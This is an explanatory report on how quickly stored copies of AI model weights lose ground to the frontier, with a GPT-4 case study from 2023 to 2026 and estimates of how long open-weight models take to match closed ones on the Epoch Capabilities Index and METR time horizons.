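# How fast preserved AI model weights fall behind the frontier

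## What a frozen copy is and how its decline is measured

A frozen copy of an AI model is a stored set of the model's weights that its holder can run but its developer no longer trains. Weights are the numbers, billions or trillions of them, that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives good answers. A copy made today will answer the same questions equally well in ten years, if there is a machine to run it on. But a copy that was at the frontier (the most capable model known at a given date) when it was stored falls further behind as developers release stronger models.

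Anyone can copy an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for download. A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, so outsiders can send it questions but can't copy the weights.

To run a preserved model, a holder needs chips and software as well as the file of weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, an ordinary amount of disk space. Running the model at a useful speed, though, requires keeping all the weights in fast memory, which takes about 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. The holder also needs the software that divides the work among those chips and the tokenizer, a table for turning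 text into numbers and back. The number of chips limits how many instances of the model can run at once, and how quickly.

Archivists preserve old models as a record, and scientists need the exact model to repeat an experiment on it. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least the lifetime of the company. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the downsides of retiring a model: some users value that particular model, researchers can no longer study it, and there may be risks to safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company exempted the popular Opus 3 from the usual shutdown but promised nothing similar for later models,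 because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number.

Storage is cheap by comparison. Occasionally restarting an old model falls somewhere in between, and readers commenting on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* disagreed about its cost. The computing cost of one session is negligible, but the cost of reinstalling all the software the model depends on may not be. Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, welcomed the promise but noted that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggested that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if the company ceases to exist.

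Another motive for keeping copies is political. If one company or government came to control the most advanced AI alone, everybody else would have only the models they already held. Spreading copies of a recent frontier model among several holders would leave them with one that nobody could switch off. Anthropic's promise does little for this purpose, because the same company holds both the old models and the new ones. If a copy loses most of its value within a year, somebody also has to keep replacing it with a newer one for this protection to last.

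### Two scales for capability

Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are poor instruments for following a model over years. Strong models soon score near 100% on an old test, and weak ones score near zero on a new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to one common scale. The research institute Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

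expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. The fit does not use release dates, so the steady rise in the fitted scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. How much a difference matters on a benchmark depends on how steeply expected results rise with a model's score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A model at 150 should get 72% on ARC-AGI, the steeper of the two, and 59% on WeirdML. By the same formula, a model at 135 should get about 10% and 30%, so the 15-point drop removes most of the expected result on ARC-AGI but only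 about half of it on WeirdML.

A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158, with an interval from 155 to 166, so a gap of a few points between two models may not reflect a real difference in ability.

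The trend is more reliable than any single score. The frontier rose 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), or just under 15 points a year. scaling01 fitted a line to OpenAI's models alone and got 14.3 points a year. For the frontier as a whole, 14 to 15 points a year is a fair working figure, but the rate depends on which company is treated as the leader. Anthropic's models rise by 18 points a year, or by 25 if Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not offer to the public, is included. Anthropic has made a further frontier release since Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026).

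The other scale is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of frontier models has doubled about every four months. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon, so 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, which is consistent with the four-month rate.

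The time horizon is more reliable for comparing a frozen copy with the frontier than as an absolute measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ratio between the copy's horizon and the frontier's depends on the doubling time, and an error that scales both horizons equally cancels out of it.

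A more serious doubt is whether the index holds for every kind of task. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". It includes work that calls for judgment, on which the models did much worse. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks a model can handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, an old copy falls behind more slowly in messy work than the index suggests.

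However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding, from Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. A constant 15 points a year is a simplification, and it may understate how fast the copy falls behind.

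### A lag of four months is not an age of four months

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. That lag can stay at four months for years because open-weight developers keep releasing new models. A frozen copy does not change, so it falls a further month behind every month. A copy of the best closed model stored in January 2026 will be twelve months behind in January 2027, and a copy of the best open-weight model stored on the same day will be sixteen months behind, even if the published lag is still four months.

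"Lag" can mean either the time since the frontier was at the follower's current level (backward-looking lag) or the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level (forward-looking lag). Suppose the frontier is at 150 points and gains 15 a year, while the follower is at 140 and gains 10 a year. The frontier passed 140 eight months ago, so the backward-looking lag is eight months. The follower will need twelve months to reach 150, so the forward-looking lag is twelve months. The two lags are equal only when the frontier and the follower improve at the same rate.

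Most published figures are for the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking lag is a forecast. The difference can be large. scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of about five months for Kimi K3, but expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview nine to eleven months after its announcement. For a frozen copy of a frontier model, the backward-looking lag is its age, and there is no forward-looking lag because the copy doesn't improve and so never catches up with newer models.

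### Three measures of decline

The plainest measure is the gap to the leader. If the frontier gains *r* points a year and the copy was at the frontier when its holder stored it *a* years ago, then

gap in ECI points = r × a

Horizons grow by doubling, so there the gap is a ratio. With a doubling time *d*, in the same unit as the age,

frontier's horizon / copy's horizon = 2^(a/d)

For a copy that was already behind on the day of storage, its lag at that date is added to *a*.

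Another way to look at the copy is to ask when a free download will be as good. Let *C* be the copy's score, *O* the score of the best open-weight model on the day of storage, and *f* the yearly gain of open-weight models:

years until a free equal = (C − O) / f

This is the forward-looking lag again, with others catching up to the copy. Once they do, the copy gives its holder nothing the public lacks, though it may still be worth keeping as a record or in case the download disappears.

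Replacement cost is what it would take today to train a model as capable as the copy. If the original training cost *K*, and better methods and data cut the computation needed for a fixed capability by a factor *g* each year, then

replacement cost = K / g^a

The formula holds chip prices constant and leaves out the staff and data that a newcomer would also need. Researchers disagree widely about *g*, so the table uses two illustrative values for a model that cost $100 million to train. It assumes a frontier pace of 15 points a year and one doubling every four months.

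| Age of the copy | Points behind | Share of the frontier's horizon | Replacement cost, g = 3 | Replacement cost, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | about 1/3 | $58 million | $32 million |
| 12 months | 15 | 1/8 | $33 million | $10 million |
| 24 months | 30 | 1/64 | $11 million | $1 million |

A twelve-month-old copy is 15 points behind the frontier model. If the frontier model can complete tasks of sixteen hours, the copy can complete tasks of two hours, or one eighth as long. A 10% error in the doubling time would change that fraction only slightly, to between a seventh and a tenth. The replacement cost is far less certain, because the two values of *g* give costs that differ by a factor of three after one year and eleven after two. A free open-weight model as capable as the copy would already be available if open-weight developers need nine to eleven months to catch up,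 as in the forecast for Mythos Preview.

### Uses with and without an opponent

These measures describe the gap between a frozen copy and the frontier, not a loss of ability. The copy in the example can still do the two-hour tasks it could do when its holder stored it. Whether the gap matters depends on what the copy is used for.

Translation, medical advice and routine programming are absolute uses, where only the model's own ability matters. A clinic that found a model good enough for checking prescriptions does not get worse answers because a better model exists elsewhere. In these uses the copy ages mainly because the world changes, as new drugs come out, guidelines are revised and programming libraries drop old commands. The holder can make up for some of this by supplying current documents along with the question. The copy also falls behind on running costs, though more slowly. Anthropic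 says that Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and sells it at a lower price, but neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures these gains. The holder of an old model may therefore pay more for worse work, although the model can still do the job.

In contested uses, such as defending a network, trading, negotiating or fighting a lawsuit, an opponent has a newer model. A defence that held last year can fail this year, even though the copy hasn't changed, because the attacker's model has improved. The relevant measures are the copy's gap to the leading model and the number of chips on each side, since an opponent with more chips can run more instances at once.

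An archivist cares about what old weights can do, regardless of how they compare with newer models. Someone who keeps a copy as insurance against a single dominant developer mostly expects to use it in competition with people who have better models, so it becomes less useful for that purpose as it falls another 15 points behind each year. But people cut off from the leader's products could still use the copy for translation, medical advice and programming, and it would do these as well as the best model available on the day they stored it.

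## GPT-4's weights from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A copy of its weights stored that day and left unchanged would have been three and a half years old by September 2026, which is long enough to check the measures of decline against a real record.

Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, so GPT-4's score moves slightly between editions. It was 125.6 in the October 2025 table and 126.2 in the September 2026 table. The uncertainty is larger than that change, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130 in the September table. The table below compares the copy with the best publicly available model at each date. GPT-6 Astra came out just too late for the September edition, and later estimates of its score are 166 or 167.

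| Date | Best public model | ECI | Copy's gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 0 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| March 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 32.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166–167 | about 40 |

The copy fell behind by just under 12 points a year on average, but it lost almost no ground in the first year and about 16 points a year after that. Someone who assumed a steady 15 points a year in March 2023 would have expected a gap of 52 points by now, about 12 more than the actual gap.

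GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that the frontier began improving 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that training have improved by only 6 points a year. GPT-4.5 was the best of them in March 2025, at 137.6, so without reasoning models the copy of GPT-4 would have been 11 points behind then instead of 16.5.

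Models released after GPT-4 fell behind sooner than it did. A year after release, a copy of Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) was 16 points behind the frontier, and a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) was 17.5 points behind. Copies of o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) each fell about 12.5 points behind in their first year. These figures include only models that anyone could buy, so a holder of GPT-5 would have been further behind a user of Claude Mythos Preview.

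The time horizon shows a steeper fall. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, about the longest its present tasks can measure reliably. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to April 2026, 37 months after GPT-4's release. The newer model's horizon is at least 274 times as long, or just over eight doublings, so it doubled about every 4.5 months or less on average. GPT-4's figure comes from METR's January 2026 table, published before a March correction that lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, while the Mythos Preview figure was published after it. A 20% error in either figure would change the doubling time by about a week.

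### The first free equal

When OpenAI released GPT-4, the best open-weight model was Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scores 109.7, more than 16 points below GPT-4. The first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1, released on 23 July 2024. Its largest version (405 billion parameters) scores 129.0. Epoch AI's editions of October 2025, May 2026 and September 2026 all give the same date, so the copy outscored every free download for sixteen months.

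That date depends on a strict comparison of best estimates. When Epoch AI calculates average lags, it counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older model is significantly better. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, trailed GPT-4 by less than a point in all three editions and would almost certainly pass that test. The uncertainty in GPT-4's own score matters more. The first match was Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, after thirteen months, if GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval, or Microsoft's Phi-4 in December 2024, after twenty-one months, if it is at the top.

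Individual benchmarks give a similar range. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) reports that it took 13 months for a Llama model to match GPT-4 on HumanEval (short programming problems) and MATH (competition mathematics), and 18 months for a Qwen model to match it on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). RedMonk warns that developers usually report these scores themselves and that test questions can leak into training data.

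Which version of GPT-4 was preserved also matters. OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, and the updated version scores about 122, four points below the original, although the two intervals overlap. Llama 3-70B passed the June version ten months later, in April 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Epoch AI measured 33% for the June version, 38% for Llama 3-70B and 51% for Llama 3.1-405B. Guessing would give 25%, and the margin of error is about as large as the difference between the first two scores.

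Llama 3.1-405B, the free model that matched GPT-4 in July 2024, needs six data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run at one byte per parameter. Phi-4 has only 14 billion parameters and scores 131, so from December 2024 anyone with a single suitable chip could run a model at least as good as the preserved copy of GPT-4.

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* quotes a 1 May post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep the weights on a "special hard drive to give to some historians in the future". He named neither the historians nor a date, and his promise, like Anthropic's, gives nobody else a copy. By the time of his post, the frontier was 21 points above GPT-4, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, was more than 13 points above it.

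### How far a holder could improve the copy

The holder of a frozen copy can improve it without the developer's help. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the methods known at the time. The holder can give the model tools such as a search engine, write better prompts, run it inside agent software that splits up a task and feeds back results, or have it produce many answers and select the best. The holder can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a small amount of new data.

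Davidson and colleagues compared these different methods by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement, a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain. A method with a gain of 5 helps as much as training the model with five times the computation. Most of the methods they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

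These multiples are worth only a few points on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which lies between the figures for the 70-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama 3.1. Meta used 4.8 times as much computation on the larger version, and it scores 3.5 points higher. At that rate, a fivefold gain is worth about 4 points and a twentyfold gain about 7. Since March 2024, the frontier has risen 7 points roughly every five months. The conversion is rough because it relies on two models with uncertain scores. It may also overstate the improvement, because Davidson and colleagues took their gains from published results on tasks that suited each method, whereas the ECI covers many kinds of task.

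Agent software can make a much larger difference on particular tasks. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to the original GPT-4, on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in published software. When the model was given files that looked relevant and had to write a fix in one go, it fixed 1.3% of the bugs. With software that let it search the code, edit files and run tests, it fixed 12.5%. For newer models, RedMonk reports about 81% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and 88% for Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 bugs that people had checked.

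The March 2023 version of GPT-4 would probably gain less than its successor did. The standard model could handle 8,192 tokens at once, or roughly 6,000 words, including instructions, documents and the answer. A long agent session soon exceeds that. OpenAI did not train the model to request tools in a fixed format until the June update, so anyone holding the March weights would have to get that behaviour through prompts or fine-tuning.

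Letting a model compute for longer on each answer also helps, up to a point. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 136.2 when it answers directly, 138.2 with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning and 139.1 with up to 64,000. Extra time alone should help GPT-4 less because, unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wasn't trained to reason at length. Someone with the weights could still have it answer a question many times and take the most common answer.

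Results from fine-tuning depend on the data. Hermes 2 Theta, a version of Llama 3-70B fine-tuned by Nous Research and Arcee AI, got 37% on GPQA Diamond, against 38% for Meta's own version. DeepSeek did much better when it trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own stronger model, R1. The resulting model scores 136.4, nine points more than the original Llama 3.3 70B.

A similar gain would raise the copy of GPT-4 to about 135, the frontier score in September 2024, and cut its gap to GPT-6 Astra from 40 points to a little over 30. But a holder who can download R1 to produce the training answers can also use R1 itself, which scores higher than the improved copy would. Fine-tuning on another model's answers therefore makes most sense for a holder with a special reason to keep using GPT-4. A holder without access to any stronger model would have to rely on prompts, agent software and repeated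 answers.

These methods probably won't close the gap to the frontier, because users of newer models can apply them too. But in uses without an opponent, a copy that fixes one in eight software faults is still more useful than one that fixes one in eighty.

### Knowledge that ends in 2021

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the cutoff for most of the model's training data. The copy's knowledge was already eighteen months old on release day, and five years old by September 2026. The official date is only a guide. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compared models with successive versions of the same documents and found that a model's knowledge of a source often ends at a different date from the one its developer states. One reason is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text.

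The model may answer questions about anything that has changed since its training with outdated information and no sign of doubt. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *FreshLLMs* using 600 questions. Some had answers that never change, some had answers that change slowly or quickly, and some rested on a false premise. Models of every size struggled with fast-changing facts and false premises when they had no access to a search engine.

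Adding search results to the prompt, arranged by date, raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 49 percentage points under strict grading, which fails an answer if any claim in it is false or out of date. So retrieval (looking up documents and supplying them with the question) makes up for much of the model's outdated knowledge, at least for facts that are written down where a search can find them.

Retrieval is less effective at updating skills. A programmer who wants GPT-4 to use a software library from 2025 has to supply the documentation, and the model's limit of 6,000 words may not leave room for enough of it, let alone the programmer's own code. A newer model was trained on thousands of examples of the library in use. Retrieval also needs a current source. A holder who expects to lose access to the leading models may still have the internet, but one preparing for a wider breakdown would have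 to store reference works along with the weights, and those would also go out of date.

### What the copy can still do

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 67% on HumanEval in OpenAI's 2023 tests. The preserved copy can still draft a letter, summarise a short report, translate between major languages, explain a school subject or write a small program. People paid for such help in 2023. Most of these tasks take a person a few minutes, in line with GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes.

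GPT-4 cannot solve most longer or less familiar problems. Epoch AI's formula gives a model at GPT-4's level an expected score of about 2% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and gives GPT-6 Astra about 99%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the expected scores are about 18% and 84%.

A preserved copy of GPT-4 is now weaker than models that anyone can download. The open-weight Kimi K3 scores 157, 31 points more than GPT-4. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is also open-weight and can run on a single data-centre chip, scores 142. A person who held GPT-4's weights today would do better to download one of these for nearly any practical purpose, except work that needs GPT-4 itself, such as repeating an experiment from 2023.

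## How long open-weight models take to match closed ones

GPT-4 outscored every open-weight model for sixteen months. Later frontier models have lost their lead sooner, but published estimates of the open-weight lag range from about six weeks to ten months. The estimates differ mainly because analysts use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

### Epoch AI's three months and four months

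Epoch AI has measured the lag on its index twice. For January 2023 to October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by 3.5 months on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and by 7 index points (0 to 14), though its headline gives the lag as three months. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points (7 to 11).

The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the first estimate's interval includes four months and the two estimates used different methods. In 2025, Epoch AI plotted the record scores of closed and open-weight models over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines across all capability levels. In 2026, it measured the lag on each day of the period and averaged the daily values.

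The gap also varied widely around both averages. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. A few months later, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The two figures for 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, seem to contradict each other. GPT-5.5 (158.2) scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5 (150.0), and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. At that pace, open-weight models that are 8 points behind should be more than four months behind.

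Much of the difference comes from the rule for counting a match. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results at random, refits the index each time and compares the two models in every refit. The open-weight model only has to win 5% of these comparisons to count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six.

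The stricter figure is close to the trend. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes just under seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were released further apart than that, partly because GPT-5.5 Pro, released alongside GPT-5.5, was the best model at the time and scored a point higher. The frontier also moves in steps, so the time between any two releases can easily differ from the trend by a month or two.

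One match from the May 2026 table shows how much the result depends on the rule for what counts as a match. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so by best estimates K2.6 has not matched it. The frontier passed K2.6's level when Gemini 3 Pro came out, which means K2.6 was five months behind at its release.

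But the gap between the two models is less than 2 points, and each score has an interval more than 10 points wide, so K2.6 would very probably pass the 5% test. It might also pass against GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, December 2025). If so, the first models it clearly did not match were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February 2026, and K2.6 was only two and a half months behind when it was released.

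### How long a copy keeps its lead

These averages are backward-looking, whereas the holder of a copy wants to know how long a particular model stays ahead of everything free, counting from the day its developer released it. The scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table give that directly for three models that led the index on release:

| Closed model | Release | First open-weight model within two points | First open-weight model with a higher score |
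|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version), 5.3 months | Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version), 7.2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version), 3.3 months | Kimi K2.5, 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 5.7 months | Kimi K2.6, 8.4 months |

On a strict comparison, these three copies kept their lead for seven to nine months, about half as long as GPT-4 did. If scores within two points count as a match, they kept it for three to six months.

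The strict figures are longer than Epoch AI's strict average of six months because they count from an earlier date. The lag for a copy of GPT-5 is counted from GPT-5's release in August. K2.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5, so Epoch AI counts from the release of the first model to exceed K2.6's score, which was Gemini 3 Pro in November, more than three months after GPT-5.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and an error of a point or two in any score would change the dates. For most purposes, someone holding a copy of the weights would hardly notice a two-point difference, so the shorter figures may better indicate when the copy stops being useful as the best model available without its developer's permission. The longer figures are more suitable if small differences matter, as they can in contested uses.

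### Public and private tests

Another way to measure the lag is to set a threshold at every 5% step on each benchmark and measure the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so the lag for each of those thresholds is 4.3 months.

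Seventeen benchmarks give about 110 such crossings. Open-weight models are now four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers withhold. The lag on both kinds was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Because the two groups share no benchmarks, the growth is less likely to be an accident of one set of tests.

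The difference probably arises because developers tune their models to tests they can see. They may fail to remove test questions from the training data, or they may train on tasks that closely resemble the test. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, and says its own four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low, since its index includes many public benchmarks.

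Several weaknesses in the method instead make open-weight models look further behind than they are. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at an early one because most benchmarks test more of them. If nobody tested the open-weight model that would have crossed first, the measured lag grows until a later one crosses. Claude Opus 4.7 initially judged which crossings to reject for this reason, and human reviewers overturned some of its rejections but added none.

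Bad hosting may also account for part of the lag on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers such as METR and Epoch AI avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own servers and instead use other companies that run the open-weight model and promise not to keep any data. These companies can make mistakes in setting up a model that lower its scores in ways that are hard to detect. Closed models don't have this problem because they run on their developers' servers. The holder of a frozen copy faces the same risk, since a small software error can make a perfectly stored model perform worse than it did on its developer's servers.

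Closed developers have also had some advantages on private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and testing through developers' servers has partly exposed ARC-AGI's puzzles. If this raised closed models' scores, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have. Finally, all the benchmarks in the reasoning group are private, so some of the difference between public and private tests may be a difference between reasoning and other skills.

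A newer test shows that keeping the tasks private does not by itself produce a long lag. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on AA-Briefcase, an unpublished set of realistic office tasks with thousands of input files. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came second with a rating of 1,543. Claude Fable 5, a closed model released five weeks earlier, scored 1,574, which on the usual scale for such ratings means it would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, is rated 727 points below K3 and would win fewer than 2% of comparisons with it. In this kind of work, open-weight models therefore went from far behind to nearly level with closed ones in three months.

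Neither kind of benchmark covers messy work with no clear right answer. One guess is that the lag there is even longer, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The lag may rise and fall in cycles instead of following a steady trend, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. At the start of each era, one closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, and then the others work out the method and catch up.

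For each era, Cloutier and colleagues chose about four benchmarks that people cared about at the time, set the best result on each to 100 and averaged the scores. They then timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of the era:

- In the early scaling era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2-70B only 39.9. Open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, about twenty months after the launch of ChatGPT.
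- In the reasoning era, R1 started 12 points behind, and its May 2025 version closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview.
- In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves from one era to the next. The ECI gives less support for this, because the result depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. In the index, R1 passed o1-preview in January 2025, after only 4.3 months, so the catch-up time did not fall between the second era and the third. Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, almost the same as GPT-5, and K2.6 passed both on the same day, 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 came out and 8.4 months after GPT-5 did. One reason to start with Opus 4.5 is that many people consider it the first reliable agent, but Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did better on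 their agentic tests.

The idea of cycles holds up better than the halving. In Epoch AI's data, the gap closed completely in mid-2024 and opened again with the first reasoning models. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had spent the preceding year making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of more capable, which gave followers a nearly fixed target. A holder's copy should therefore keep its lead longer if it was made just after a leader introduced a new method than if it was made at the end of a cycle.

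The lag has changed differently on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) covers the 23 open-weight models that each set a new open-weight record on the index, and measures how much earlier a closed model had first scored as high. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has recently been between 2 and 3.5 months. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

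So the lag on this index was near its longest at almost the same time as the lag on the seventeen benchmarks was near its shortest. This is partly because DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, only a few weeks after V3. It is also because Artificial Analysis scores old models on today's hard tests, where models from 2023 and 2024 all do badly and their order is unreliable. The recent figures are more reliable, but they mainly reflect agentic and coding tasks, which scaling01 calculates make up 58% of the index.

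Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. This lag looks longer than Epoch AI's estimates for open-weight models, although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that until July 2024 the best open-weight models were American, mostly Meta's, and Chinese developers were further behind. The other is that Epoch AI used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

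Since Meta stopped setting open-weight records, the two lags have been nearly the same. How long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one now depends on a handful of Chinese companies and whether they keep publishing weights. For now, they are publishing more. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reports that President Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source in July 2026, and that Alibaba, which used to keep its largest models closed, announced an open-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters the same month. If these companies changed their policy, preserved closed models would stay ahead of open-weight ones for longer, even if Chinese research continued at the same pace.

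### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Moonshot reported that the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three closed models were less than two months old. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, against 60 for Fable 5.

At face value, these results would mean that open-weight models had almost caught up. scaling01 estimates K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index at 1.2 to 1.6 months. But 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none seriously tested mathematics or long documents.

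The ECI gives a longer lag. Epoch AI had not yet published a score for K3 when it came out, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from the first results. That is between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it was announced. Comparing fitted trend lines gives a lag of 6.1 months. The later score of 157 is still below GPT-5.4 Pro's, so the lag was still at least 4.4 months.

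K3 did worse on the hardest mathematics. On FrontierMath it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) adds that British government testers found K3 far behind in cyber tasks, and suggests that both weaknesses could be signs of distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

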